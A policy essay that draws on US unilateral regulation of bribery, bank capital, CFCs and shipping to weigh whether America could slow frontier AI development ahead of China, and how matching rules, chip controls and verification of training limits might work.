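The United States has more than once bound its own firms without waiting for rival countries to do the same. It set labour and safety rules for its ships in 1915, banned its companies from bribing foreign officials in 1977, banned most aerosol sprays that used ozone-depleting gases in 1978, and ordered minimum capital levels for its banks in 1983. Other countries agreed to similar rules about 20 years later for bribery, nine for ozone and five for banking. In shipping, many owners moved their ships to another country's register.

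### Bribery abroad

The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA) of December 1977 made it a crime for American companies to give foreign officials anything of value to win or keep business. It also covered foreign companies with securities on US exchanges, and it required listed companies to keep accurate books, because many had paid bribes from secret funds. According to Corporate Compliance Insights' *Bribery Beyond Borders* (2025), no country had previously tried to criminalize bribery outside its borders.

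After the Watergate scandal, more than 450 companies admitted to questionable or illegal payments. Congress responded with the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act (FCPA), without waiting for other countries to act. *Enforcing the FCPA* (Brewster, 2017) shows that the senators behind the law worried less about business ethics than about the Cold War, because the bribes had embarrassed friendly governments and made capitalism look corrupt.

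American companies said they would lose contracts to foreign rivals. Germany and Britain did not prohibit foreign bribery, and companies there could deduct bribes from their taxes. The General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed 250 large industrial companies for *Impact Of Foreign Corrupt Practices Act On U.S. Business* (1981). More than 30 per cent of the respondents with foreign business blamed the anti-bribery rules for lost American business. But the survey measured what companies believed, and they had an incentive to blame a law they disliked.

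Studies of actual business reached different conclusions. Graham, in *The Foreign Corrupt Practices Act* (1984), compared the American market share in countries where the law reportedly discouraged trade with the share elsewhere, and found no difference. Beck, Maher and Tschoegl (1991) found a small loss of exports to bribe-prone countries outside Latin America, but none within it. Hines (1995), in *Forbidden Payment*, found that four indicators of American business activity in bribe-prone countries fell sharply after 1977, while bribery remained about as important to foreign business as before. These findings are partly compatible, because Hines looked at investment as well as exports, and a company can stop building factories in a country while still selling to it.

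A sharp fall is still surprising given how little the government enforced the law. Brewster counts only 40 cases between 1977 and 1996, and the ten largest fines averaged less than $10 million. Large companies may have obeyed anyway. About 90 per cent of GAO's respondents had written codes of conduct, nearly all of which covered improper foreign payments. But other causes, such as the debt crises of the early 1980s, may explain some of the fall.

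Brewster argues that weak enforcement was deliberate. Presidents kept the law but protected American companies from most of its cost, so the expected penalty stayed low even though the offence was a crime. One would expect this from a regulator with a stake in the competition. It makes the FCPA a weaker example of a country acting alone than its dates suggest, because for most of those 20 years the law restricted American companies less in practice than its text required.

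The law gave American companies a reason to want their rivals bound too. Some lobbied for repeal, but others, notably General Electric, pressed for a treaty. For years the US government made little progress toward one. Talks at the United Nations stalled over Cold War politics and over whether to treat every payment to South Africa's apartheid government as illicit. Other countries' trade negotiators said corruption wasn't a trade issue.

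In the 1990s, economists at the World Bank and elsewhere produced evidence that corruption damaged development, and bribery scandals in Germany, France and Britain made it hard for politicians there to defend the practice. Transparency International, a new campaign group, worked with the American negotiator. In December 1997 members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly rich countries, signed a convention that required them to make foreign bribery a crime. American persistence kept the subject on the agenda, but the scandals were probably just as important.

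Enforcement then grew greatly. US agencies brought 428 cases between 1997 and 2016, and seven of the ten largest penalties fell on foreign companies, led by Germany's Siemens at $800 million. Brewster argues that the treaty made it acceptable for American prosecutors to pursue foreign companies and led other governments to help them collect evidence. Prosecutors could therefore enforce the law without handing business to foreign rivals. The timing fits this explanation only loosely, since *The Political Economy of the FCPA* (2017) counts 52 enforcement actions by the end of 2000. Most of the growth came after a 2002 law on corporate accounting gave prosecutors more information. The treaty probably made tough enforcement politically possible but did not produce it immediately.

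American prosecutions also seem to have pushed other countries to act. Kaczmarek and Newman (2011), in *The Long Arm of the Law*, found that countries where American prosecutors had intervened were twenty times more likely to enforce their own bribery laws. The association may not be causal, since prosecutors may have found cases more easily in countries whose authorities were already willing to help. But it is very large, and governments could be expected to act when they see their companies' fines going to Washington.

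Even so, most of the convention's members were enforcing it little or not at all 20 years after signing. Members could also lose business to countries outside it. *The OECD Anti-Bribery Convention*, a study of trade, finds that exports to more corrupt countries fell by a relative 13.1 per cent for standardized products and 3.3 per cent for specialized ones. One explanation for the difference is that officials could easily buy a standardized product from a seller still willing to bribe. Another is that bribes are easier to hide in complicated contracts, so sellers of specialized goods may have changed their behaviour less.

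The treaty also left the argument at home unsettled. In February 2025, 27 years after other countries had agreed to follow, President Trump paused enforcement of the FCPA, saying it put American companies at a disadvantage. The Justice Department resumed enforcement that June with narrower priorities.

### Bank capital

A bank's capital is the funding from its owners, which absorbs losses before its creditors lose anything. More capital makes a bank safer but usually raises its costs. In August 1982 Mexico announced that it couldn't pay its debts. By then, several of the largest American banks had lent Latin America more than their entire capital.

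Congress responded in November 1983 by increasing the American contribution to the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which was lending to the indebted countries. The same law told regulators to set minimum capital levels for banks. By 1985 regulators required banks to hold total capital of 6 per cent of assets. American banks objected that Japanese rivals could hold less capital and therefore lend more cheaply. Japanese banks won more than a third of international lending in the 1980s, though cheap funding was probably not the only reason.

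Congress anticipated this objection in the 1983 law, which told American officials to encourage other governments to strengthen their own banks. Little happened until January 1987, when the United States and Britain announced a joint standard and suggested they might apply it to foreign banks in their markets. A large international bank could hardly stay out of both New York and London. Japan soon reached an agreement with them, and in July 1988 the leading financial countries adopted the Basel Accord. It required banks to hold capital of at least 8 per cent of their assets by the end of 1992, with risky loans counting for more than safe ones.

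The usual explanation for the accord is shared risk. Banks lend to one another across borders, so a failure in one country can spread to the rest. Every regulator would therefore like banks to hold more capital, but each fears that acting alone would put its own banks at a disadvantage. On this account, regulators face the same problem as developers A and B, and an agreement leaves them all better off. The political scientist Ethan Kapstein (1989) argues that regulators came to share an understanding of the danger, and that the United States and Britain led the others to a common rule.

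Oatley and Nabors (1998), in *Redistributive Cooperation*, think the accord owed more to American domestic politics. Voters disliked what looked like a rescue of reckless banks and wanted stricter rules, but the banks did not want to bear the cost. An international standard let politicians satisfy the voters and impose part of the cost on Japanese banks. Oatley and Nabors emphasize that the other countries agreed only after the United States had used its financial power to make it impossible to keep the existing rules, which Japan may have preferred.

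Both motives appear in the accord itself, which aimed to make the banking system sounder and reduce "competitive inequality". A paper from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, questions whether common capital rules achieve either aim. If the negotiators mainly wanted to weaken Japanese banks, they did it poorly. They let banks count as capital 45 per cent of the unrealized gains on shares they held, which helped Japanese banks while the Tokyo market was booming. John Wagster's study of bank share prices (1996) found that Japanese banks' shareholders gained as the accord took shape.

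Agreement quickly followed a threat to market access, which supports Oatley and Nabors on how it came about. That doesn't show that the danger was a pretext, since American officials could have wanted both safer banks and an advantage over Japan. Whether the agreement came from shared danger or from pressure matters for anyone hoping to repeat it, because shared danger helps only if the rival sees it too, while pressure can work on a rival that doesn't.

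### Ozone

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were rising into the stratosphere and destroying the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light. Companies used CFCs in spray cans, refrigerators, foam and solvents. According to the Environmental Protection Agency's *Regulatory History of CFCs and Other Stratospheric Ozone-Depleting Chemicals (to 1993)* (1993), three American agencies banned CFCs as propellants in most spray cans in March 1978 but allowed some other uses in sprays.

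Manufacturers had bought full-page newspaper advertisements questioning the science, and they objected to giving up a large market over an unproven theory. But deodorant makers could obey the ban and keep selling deodorant, because other propellants, such as butane and propane, were cheap, and many customers had already switched to pumps and roll-ons.

A few other countries also acted on CFC aerosols. EPA's *Government Ban on Fluorocarbon Gases in Aerosol Products Begins October 15* (1978) reports that Sweden planned a ban starting in June 1979, that Canada had obtained voluntary cuts and was preparing regulations, and that the Netherlands required labels. The large producers in Britain and France faced much less pressure. The American ban also covered only aerosols. EPA considered wider limits in 1980 but let them lapse, and other uses of CFCs kept growing.

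DuPont, the world's dominant CFC producer, had scaled back its work on substitutes when the threat of regulation receded, but in 1986 it supported international limits. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, argue that it did so largely out of self-interest. CFCs were becoming less profitable, and international rules would create a market for newer chemicals that could earn DuPont more. The company also feared that the United States would impose limits alone, which gave it good reason to want them everywhere. Strict American rules had become more likely, whatever other countries did, after British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in May 1985.

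In September 1987 the United States and 22 other countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which committed them to cut CFCs to 50 per cent of 1986 levels by 1998. Two clauses addressed the fear of acting alone. The Protocol would take effect only after countries responsible for at least two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it, and members then had to stop importing CFCs from non-members. A country that stayed out to sell CFCs would therefore lose most of its customers. The EPA issued the American rules in August 1988 but delayed their effect until the Protocol was in force.

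Developing countries had less reason to join the Protocol, since they had caused little of the damage and would have to pay for substitutes. It gave them an extra ten years to comply, and in 1990 the members agreed on a fund to cover developing countries' costs. China joined the next year.

The United States stood to gain from cutting CFCs even if no other country did, so for it the ozone problem was not really a prisoner's dilemma. The EPA estimated in 1988 that the country would gain about $1.4 trillion by acting alone, at a cost of $21 billion, mainly because fewer Americans would die of skin cancer. If other countries took part, the gain would rise to about $3.6 trillion. These figures count benefits very far into the future, but acting alone would still have been worthwhile if they were wrong by a factor of ten.

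Acting first still put the United States at a disadvantage. Because the Protocol measured cuts from 1986 levels, countries that still used CFCs in spray cans could make their first reductions there cheaply. The United States had already made those cuts in 1978 and had to start with harder cases such as refrigeration. A country that restrains itself early might therefore want any later agreement to measure cuts from the date its own restraint began.

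The United States later added a tax on ozone-depleting chemicals. The Institute for Local Self-Reliance's *CFC Phaseout* explains that importers paid the same tax as domestic producers, and that exporters got it back. The government also taxed imported goods according to the chemicals typically used to make them. This let American companies compete with untaxed foreign ones at home and abroad.

### Shipping

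The Seamen's Act of 1915 limited sailors' hours and improved their food and quarters. It also required ships to carry more lifeboats and most of each crew to understand their officers' orders. Shipowners said the law would drive American-flagged ships from the oceans. The Pacific Mail Steamship Company sold much of its fleet that year and blamed the law, although the war had also made it a very good time to sell ships.

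To counter foreign competition, the law gave foreign sailors in American ports the right to demand part of their wages and to leave their ships without being arrested. Its supporters expected these sailors to take better-paid American jobs until foreign owners had to match American wages.

Owners found it easier to avoid the law by registering their ships in another country. A ship mostly follows the law of the country where it is registered, and some countries will register almost any ship for a fee, offering what is called a flag of convenience. Tan (2024) describes how owners used Panama's flag to avoid the Seamen's Act and paid crews on the Japanese scale, which was far below Western wages. In the 1920s, owners also moved some American passenger ships to Panama's flag to escape Prohibition, according to Seafarers' Rights International's *History and role of the Flag State*.

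Americans even helped shipowners avoid their home countries' rules. Edward Stettinius, a former US secretary of state, helped set up Liberia's shipping register after the Second World War, and a company in New York handled the registrations. By 1968 the register had overtaken Britain's as the largest in the world. By 2019 more than half of all merchant ships sailed under flags of convenience.

The Geography of Transport Systems' *Largest Countries of Ship Registry, 2020* puts operating costs under these flags at 12 to 27 per cent below those of traditional fleets, mostly because of cheaper crews. Countries that lost ships responded by loosening their own rules. Norway, Denmark and Germany, among others, opened second registers where owners could hire foreign crews on cheaper terms. Nearly the opposite happened with bribery, where American companies lobbied to bind their competitors. A shipowner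 who could escape the rules for a fee had little reason to lobby for a treaty.

The rules lasted better where owners couldn't leave the national flag without losing the business. Since 1920, American law has required ships that carry goods between American ports to be American built, owned and crewed. An owner who switches to Panama's flag loses those routes. The restriction has worked, but customers pay higher freight rates because of it, so it isn't necessarily good policy.

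Ports provided a partial remedy for unsafe foreign ships. In 1982 the maritime authorities of 14 European countries agreed to inspect visiting ships whatever their flag, and to detain dangerous ones until their owners repaired them. An owner who wants to unload in Rotterdam can't avoid an inspection by registering the ship somewhere else. FreightWaves reports that inspectors delayed or detained ships under flags of convenience more often than others. But only seven of the 18 countries with poor records in 1984–85 were on a shipowners' list of such flags, and Liberia was not among the 18. An open register can evidently maintain reasonable safety standards if it wants to spare its customers delays and detentions.

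In *Flagging Standards*, DeSombre describes how competition for ship registrations can start a race to the bottom in regulation. She also finds that pressure from ports, unions and other governments has since led many registers to raise their standards to a middle level. Port inspections did much less for wages, which are the main saving for shipowners, and did not stop owners from avoiding other duties. In *Evading Corporate Responsibilities*, Vuillemey shows that companies increasingly put each ship into a separate subsidiary, which limits how much accident victims can recover, and switch the ship to a special flag for its last voyage to the scrapyard.

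### Why some rules spread

Shipping differed from the other cases in large part because shipowners could escape their country's rules by filing some paperwork and paying a registration fee. An American bank or chemical company could open foreign branches, but it couldn't escape American rules so easily. Companies that had to stay under the rules had a reason to help their government bind foreign rivals.

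Support from the firms already bound was not enough to make rival countries agree to the same rules. General Electric, for example, wanted a bribery treaty long before Germany did. Foreign governments agreed when staying out became expensive for their companies. Banks could have lost access to New York and London, and CFC producers could have lost their export markets. In the case of bribery, the penalties came mostly after the treaty, so they help explain why some countries enforced the rule but not why they signed it.

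In the ozone case, cheap substitutes mattered most. They made the first American ban affordable, and the prospect of selling newer ones turned DuPont from an opponent of regulation into a supporter. Banks have no cheap substitute for capital, but they could accept the Basel rules because their main competitors had to bear the same cost.

Four cases are too few to establish a success rate, especially since scholars are more likely to study a unilateral rule that led to a famous treaty than one that everyone ignored. They do count against the strongest claim about rival states, that a government won't bind its own firms until rivals do the same. Each time, the United States passed a real domestic rule without waiting for others. But it barely enforced its bribery law, limited its first CFC ban to products with cheap alternatives, and wrote a search for foreign cooperation into its banking law.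 Governments seem much more willing to go first when it requires little sacrifice.

### Years of waiting, months of lead

The American lead in AI is probably between four and nine months. If it is seven months and Chinese developers continue at full speed, the formula from the previous section gives the largest slowdown that the lead could cover while the United States waited for others to agree:

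| Case | First American rule | International agreement | Wait | Slowdown a 7-month lead could cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank capital | November 1983 | July 1988 | 56 months | 12.5% |
| Ozone | March 1978 | September 1987 | 114 months | 6% |
| Bribery | December 1977 | December 1997 | 240 months | 3% |

Even if an AI agreement took only as long as the banking talks, American developers could slow down by no more than an eighth without China catching up before it was reached. If they stopped completely, China would catch up in seven months, before any of these negotiations would have got very far.

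The delays in the table may be too pessimistic a guide, because governments spent many of those years doing little. The Montreal Protocol came 28 months after scientists reported the ozone hole, and the Basel Accord came 18 months after the Anglo-American announcement. Developers with a seven-month lead could slow down by 25 per cent for 28 months, or by 39 per cent for 18 months, before rivals caught up. If an AI disaster or a credible threat to market access made agreement equally urgent, the United States might be able to slow its developers noticeably while it negotiated.

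However, these agreements allowed years for compliance. Banks had more than four years to meet the Basel standard, and the Protocol's 50 per cent cut was due 11 years after its signature. If a treaty gave AI developers that long to comply, it might not affect them until well after the dangerous period it was meant to cover.

Another difference is that most of the governments the United States had to persuade were allies whose companies depended on American markets, while China is a strategic rival with a large market of its own. China's membership of the Montreal Protocol is encouraging, but the treaty already had wide support when China joined, offered funding for the transition, and didn't require China to give up a technology it considered vital to its power.

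Compliance was also easier to check, at least for ozone, because a few large companies made most of the world's CFCs and scientists could measure the gases in the atmosphere. A hidden training run is more like bribery, which both sides want to keep secret, and enforcement of the anti-bribery treaty has been the patchiest of the three.

Most importantly, in none of these cases could one side win for good. An American exporter that lost a contract to a bribe in 1980 could compete for another in 1981, and a bank that lost customers to a Japanese rival could win them back later. The United States could therefore wait 20 years for a bribery treaty without falling permanently behind, even if Hines is right about the business it lost. If a few months' lead in AI could become permanent, a government that fell behind might never catch up. If countries can catch up in AI as they do in ordinary industries,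 these cases are a better guide, and waiting several years for others to follow looks much less reckless.

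## Could domestic laws restrain rival states without a treaty?

A country that limits its own developers first can still make the limits conditional. Under a matching rule, a government tightens its limits when a rival state does the same and relaxes them when the rival speeds up. Neither state has to sign a treaty, because each passes its own laws, watches the other and responds.

The AI Futures Project suggests that domestic laws could do this for its proposed cap on AI risk. The United States would first set the cap at the level of risk it could achieve alone, then respond in kind if China adopted similar rules, or loosen the cap if China accelerated. The group thinks China might follow because it also wants AI development to be safe. The two countries' laws could then work as an international regime in practice, and perhaps lead to a formal agreement later.

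### Reciprocity and first moves

The political scientist Robert Axelrod gave the best-known evidence for reciprocity in *The Evolution of Cooperation* (1984). He invited experts to submit computer programs to play a repeated prisoner's dilemma against one another, with the same payoffs (5, 3, 1 and 0) as the game between A and B. One of the simplest programs, tit for tat, won both tournaments. It cooperates on the first move and then copies the other player's last move, which is roughly what governments would do under a matching rule.

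In Axelrod's tournaments, each program had immediate and perfect information about the other's moves, and no single round could decide the game. Governments in an AI race may not be able to observe each other this well, and a single round may be decisive. If two states are already racing, copying each other's last move would also keep them both racing.

The psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way for rival states to begin restraining themselves without a treaty in *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), which was about nuclear weapons. A state announces a small concession in advance, carries it out on schedule and invites its rival to reciprocate. It keeps making small concessions for a while even if the rival is slow to respond. Each must be small enough that the state remains safe if the rival exploits it. For AI, the first concession might be two extra months of testing before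 release.

President Kennedy did something similar in June 1963, when he announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other states didn't either. Eight weeks later the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning such tests. The announcement was not the only cause, since the three had been negotiating for years. The treaty banned only tests they could detect from a distance. It left out underground tests, which are harder to tell from earthquakes, because the governments couldn't agree on inspections.

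### The cost of finding out late

Suppose the United States is seven months ahead, and each government orders a pause on condition that the other keeps to it. China then secretly lets its developers resume at full speed, and American officials take six months to find out. By then the American lead has fallen to one month. If the American companies need another month to get their staff and computers back to frontier training, they restart level with China.

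In general:

Lead lost = months until the leader responds × (rival's speed − leader's speed)

The table shows what is left of a seven-month lead if the rival cheats at full speed:

| Months until the leader responds | Leader paused | Leader at half speed | Leader at three-quarter speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 months | 6.5 months | 6.75 months |
| 3 | 4 months | 5.5 months | 6.25 months |
| 6 | 1 month | 4 months | 5.5 months |
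| 12 | Rival 5 months ahead | 1 month | 4 months |

The first column is probably too pessimistic, because China would have less to copy during an American pause. If China needed a year to close the gap, as the AI Futures Project estimates, a six-month delay would shorten the American lead by about 3.5 months instead of six. Even so, slow detection would undermine a mild limit much less than a pause. Two governments that can't see much of each other's development could reasonably start with mild limits and tighten them as they become able to see more.

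China would need early warning too. If American developers secretly resumed, six months of cheating would increase their lead from seven months to thirteen.

A government that responds quickly will sometimes respond to a breach that never happened. If each government has a 5 per cent chance every month of wrongly concluding that the other has cheated, there is a 71 per cent chance that at least one does so within a year. Under strict tit for tat, the two could then keep retaliating against each other's retaliation. Later research on Axelrod's game found that more forgiving strategies do better when players make mistakes. But a government that waits for better evidence gives a real cheat more time.

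The two governments would also have to agree, at least tacitly, on what counts as a matching limit. A rival's law is easy to read, but it slows developers down only if it is enforced, and the United States barely enforced its foreign bribery law for 20 years. Even two honestly enforced limits can have very different effects. Suppose American developers have 16 units of computing power and Chinese developers have one. If both governments halve what developers may use, the ratio stays at 16 to 1, and Chinese officials may conclude that the rule makes their disadvantage permanent. If both set a ceiling of four units, the Americans lose three quarters of their computing power, while the Chinese could quadruple theirs before reaching the ceiling. Each side could reasonably argue that the other's preferred rule was unfair.

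### What China already requires of its developers

China has regulated generative AI longer than the United States has. Interim measures in force since August 2023 require companies to complete a security assessment and register their algorithms if they offer the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. Other binding rules cover recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and, since September 2025, labels on AI-generated content.

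These rules mainly target the content AI generates for the Chinese public. A technical standard from 2024, which developers use to prepare for the assessment, lists 31 risks, from subverting state power to discrimination and violations of privacy. Developers test the model with sample questions, and at least 90 per cent of its answers must be acceptable. Meeting the standard can delay a release, but a model that gives approved answers about Chinese politics may still be very good at cyberattacks.

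None of these rules limits the computing power a company may use for training or how capable its model may become. The 2023 measures also exempt organizations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A developer could therefore train a much stronger model and use it internally to build the next one without being subject to the measures. In this respect the Chinese rules are no better at slowing a race than the American and European ones.

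Concern for industry seems to have weakened the measures before they took effect. A draft from April 2023 would have required developers to ensure that their training data was accurate. Under the final version, issued three months later, they only had to take effective steps to improve its accuracy. The final version also added the exemption for services not offered to the public. Fear of falling behind the United States is a plausible reason for the changes, since ChatGPT had appeared only months earlier, but officials didn't cite it.

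The Chinese government can hold companies back when it wants to. In November 2020 it stopped the financial company Ant Group from selling shares two days before trading was due to begin. From July 2021 it approved no new video games for about nine months, amid worries about children's gaming. But the leadership regards AI, unlike video games, as essential to national power.

Fear of a rogue model might still persuade China's leaders to hold developers back. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi Jinping told Donald Trump in November 2026 that their countries should work together against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always stays under human control. His statement is consistent with a future limit on capability but doesn't commit China to one. For now, an order from Beijing is a less likely reason for Chinese developers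 to slow down than American developers giving them less to copy.

### The charge that pacing serves American dominance

Chinese commentators have mostly treated the American proposals as a tactic. In *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, Qi (2026) gathered several of their reactions for Global Times, a newspaper owned by the Communist Party. On this view, the technology companies that want to slow down and the officials who refuse to are both trying to preserve American dominance. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, said American companies had become nervous as Chinese models improved and predicted that none would really slow down: "They all want others to slow down while they keep running."

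Li Yong, of the China Association of International Trade, described talk of runaway AI as a face-saving excuse for companies whose huge investments hadn't given them an overwhelming advantage. Zhou Mi, at a research academy for international trade, blamed zero-sum thinking, saying that Americans assume others will treat them the way they would treat others.

The foreign ministry was more restrained. When reporters asked about the slowdown, its spokesman Guo Jiakun warned against "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition". Two weeks later he said China was willing to keep talking to the United States about AI but wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing it, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

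Global Times has reason to choose experts who agree with the party, so it is not a neutral guide to Chinese opinion. Its experts still have a point about Amodei's plan, which combines a slowdown with tighter chip controls and measures against distillation. This can easily look to someone in Beijing like a request to stay behind. But the experts don't say whether the danger is real. American companies could be self-interested and also right that faster development increases the chance of a catastrophe.

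The United States could also test Ma's prediction by slowing its own developers. If inspectors confirmed that American companies had given up months of progress, it would be harder to claim that they only wanted others to stop. Osgood hoped a unilateral concession would have this effect. It works better if the concession is clearly a large sacrifice, and worse if the government tightens chip controls in the same week.

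### Customers and chips as levers

A government can also pressure foreign developers directly by regulating what they sell in its market. In *The Brussels Effect* (2020), the legal scholar Anu Bradford explains how the EU does this without a treaty. Companies want European customers and often find it cheaper to follow the strictest rule everywhere than to make separate products. In 2018, for instance, Microsoft extended the main rights in the EU's new privacy law to its customers worldwide.

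The effect is weaker if a company can easily separate its European business or do without it. In 2024 Meta decided not to offer some of its new models in the EU, citing uncertainty about the rules. In January 2025 Italy's privacy regulator asked DeepSeek how it handled personal data. The company replied that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it, and the regulator ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. Anyone could still download DeepSeek's model weights, and the order didn't stop the company from training its next model. When the European Commission published the first signatories of its code of practice that August, they included most of the big American developers but no leading Chinese one.

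The AI Act also has little effect on models that are never sold. It generally excludes research, testing and development before a product reaches the market, as well as systems intended only for military or national security purposes. A company that wants European customers might accept stricter testing of the products it sells them. But limiting market access would do little to restrain a secret race, because a state laboratory has no customers to lose, and neither does a company that keeps its best model private to automate research.

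Chip controls are a better way to restrain secret development, because hidden training runs need chips too. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department announced that shipments of advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil would require licences, with an exemption for companies based in the United States. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that the aim was to stop Chinese companies from using such chips in other countries' data centres, and that China threatened countermeasures.

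US export controls on chips can slow China's AI development, but they give China a reason to restrain itself only if the United States offers to ease them in return. The United States hasn't made that offer. Trump suggested in November that Nvidia's Blackwell chips might be sold to China in two or three years, when they were no longer the most advanced. Those sales would depend on the age of the chips, regardless of what China did about safety.

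An offer of chips may also appeal less to China than it once did. China could already buy Nvidia's older H200 under licence, but Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said there was a "paucity of orders" as it tried to develop its own chips, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. He thought Chinese chipmakers were probably many years behind. If he is right, Chinese developers might still want to trade restraint for chips, but their government might refuse rather than depend on a supply that the United States could cut off again.

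### Promises a government can keep

Restraint at home has so far depended on what other states do, but any understanding between states, with or without a treaty, also depends on what each can enforce at home. An American president who promised China that no US company would train above a certain level would need a way to enforce that promise. Chinese officials know that without a law from Congress, a developer that wanted to race could challenge a presidential order in court.

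In *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics* (1988), the political scientist Robert Putnam argued that leaders in international negotiations play two games at once, one with foreign governments and one with the legislators, companies and voters whose support they need at home. He calls the set of deals a country's domestic politics would accept its win-set, and an agreement is possible only if the two countries' win-sets overlap. He also distinguishes deliberately breaking a promise from involuntary defection, in which a government makes a promise sincerely but can't deliver it.

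Climate policy shows how narrow the range of treaties acceptable to the Senate can be. In July 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution opposing any climate treaty that limited American emissions without also limiting those of developing countries. The United States later signed the Kyoto Protocol, which limited American emissions but not those of developing countries, and no president sent it to the Senate. An AI treaty would probably face a similar demand for limits on China. It would also need 67 votes if every senator took part, so a Democratic majority of 56 would need at least 11 Republican votes.

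One country's limits can also change its rival's domestic politics. If China offered credible limits, some American politicians who now oppose pacing because of China would lose their main argument, and a wider range of agreements could win approval in the United States. Likewise, if the United States already had a law in force, Chinese officials who favour restraint could tell their colleagues that it was not bluffing.

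The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, binds states, but private companies make most of the chemicals that could go into a weapon. Article VII therefore requires each member to use domestic law to prohibit people on its territory from doing what the treaty forbids the state to do, to punish violators, and to set up a national authority that deals with the treaty's inspectors.

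The United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997 but didn't pass the law needed to implement it until October 1998. The promised international inspections of American chemical plants began only in 2000, about three years after ratification. Congress also let the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security, and prohibited inspectors from sending samples abroad for analysis. A president negotiating inspections of AI data centres should expect both Congress and China to want similar exceptions.

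The same dependence applies to much smaller agreements. The US and China plan to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, says each government would first need a domestic system requiring companies to report serious incidents to it. Only then could the two agree on which incidents to share. The US government can't reliably warn China about incidents that companies haven't reported to it. American states now have reporting requirements or will soon, but these define incidents narrowly and set different deadlines.

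A domestic law can help to restrain a rival even if it barely slows anyone at first, because it gives the government inspectors, records and experience that it could later use to keep an international promise. In early December, companies agreed under the White House accord to hire external auditors by the end of 2026 and to set minimum standards for their technical controls by 31 January 2027, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026). The accord is a weaker basis for an international promise than a law, because a president can't offer China a commitment that the companies are free to withdraw.

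### Evidence that would convince a rival

Evidence that satisfies an American regulator may not satisfy China. The regulator worries that a company is deceiving the government, but a rival state also has to worry that the company and the government are cheating together. An American evaluator embedded in an American company does little to ease that worry, even if the evaluator is honest, and Chinese inspectors working for their own government would do as little to reassure the United States.

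The Soviet biological weapons programme shows that the worry is reasonable. The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, and in 1972 it joined the Soviet Union and other countries in signing a treaty that banned them but provided for no inspectors. The Soviet Union then built a huge secret programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, an organization that officially did civilian research. Strict laws against private weapons makers would not have stopped the programme, because the state ran it.

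The AI Futures Project thinks embedded auditors and government enforcement should be enough for domestic rules. Software can also produce cryptographic proof of what a company's computers have been running. This proof would be hard to fake unless the company physically tampered with its own machines, which the group thinks is unlikely. But a state could tamper with the machines or the supply chain that produced them, so for an international agreement the group wants checks built into hardware, such as network taps, which record the data passing between computers.

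Even perfect monitoring of known data centres would miss what the group calls dark compute, meaning unmonitored chips outside the agreement. Such chips matter more as the limits get stricter. Suppose an agreement lets each country use 5 per cent of its declared computing power to make models more capable. A country with hidden chips equal to another 5 per cent of its declared total could do twice the permitted amount of this work. In an open race in which developers use 50 per cent, the same hidden chips would add only a tenth to the work being done.

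Location records would make chips harder to hide. In December, the Singaporean newspaper Lianhe Zaobao reported that members of Congress were trying to use the annual defence bill to require that chips approved for export be able to report their location. Their aim was to enforce export controls, but a similar system could help two governments check compliance with a limit on training if both accepted it. China would be unlikely to accept a system that tracked only its own chips.

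Inspectors would also need to see more than they do under a domestic rule, and what they saw could help the other side catch up. *AI 2040: Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's scenario for an international slowdown, proposes to remove this problem by making all AI research public. That would be a large sacrifice for the country in the lead. The group thinks it makes more sense as part of an international deal than as something the United States does alone, and adds that how much the leader would lose depends on whether China would steal the secrets anyway.

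Preparation takes time that governments may not have in an emergency. The AI Futures Project thinks that if two governments agreed to a pause without preparing, each might have to shut down most of its AI chips temporarily, because neither could be sure what the other's chips were doing. With preparation, they could modify data centres so that the chips could run existing models but not train new ones, and customers would keep their service.

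The group thinks an agreement that solved these problems could gain years or even decades, compared with about one year from American limits alone. But it also warns that the longer the slowdown lasted, the more dangerous a collapse of the agreement would be, because chips would keep accumulating and both countries could then use them all at once in a very fast race. A matching rule has less of this problem because it can't hold developers back for as long.

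### The US–China dialogue in December 2026

Talks between the two governments are still far from any of this. China's commerce ministry said the first dialogue on AI took place during trade consultations in September (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). During Xi's state visit to Washington later that month, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026).

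At the end of the visit, the governments announced a continuing dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. In the official statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House calls it a dialogue on "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI in general, while China's State Council calls it a dialogue on AI.

The next exchange was due in November, when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards that the two had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions. No written statement from the talks included this agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar adds that neither government had explained how it would monitor compliance. The agreement could still be valuable if it makes accidental war less likely, but it only restrains how armies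 use AI, and developers remain free to make AI as capable as they can.

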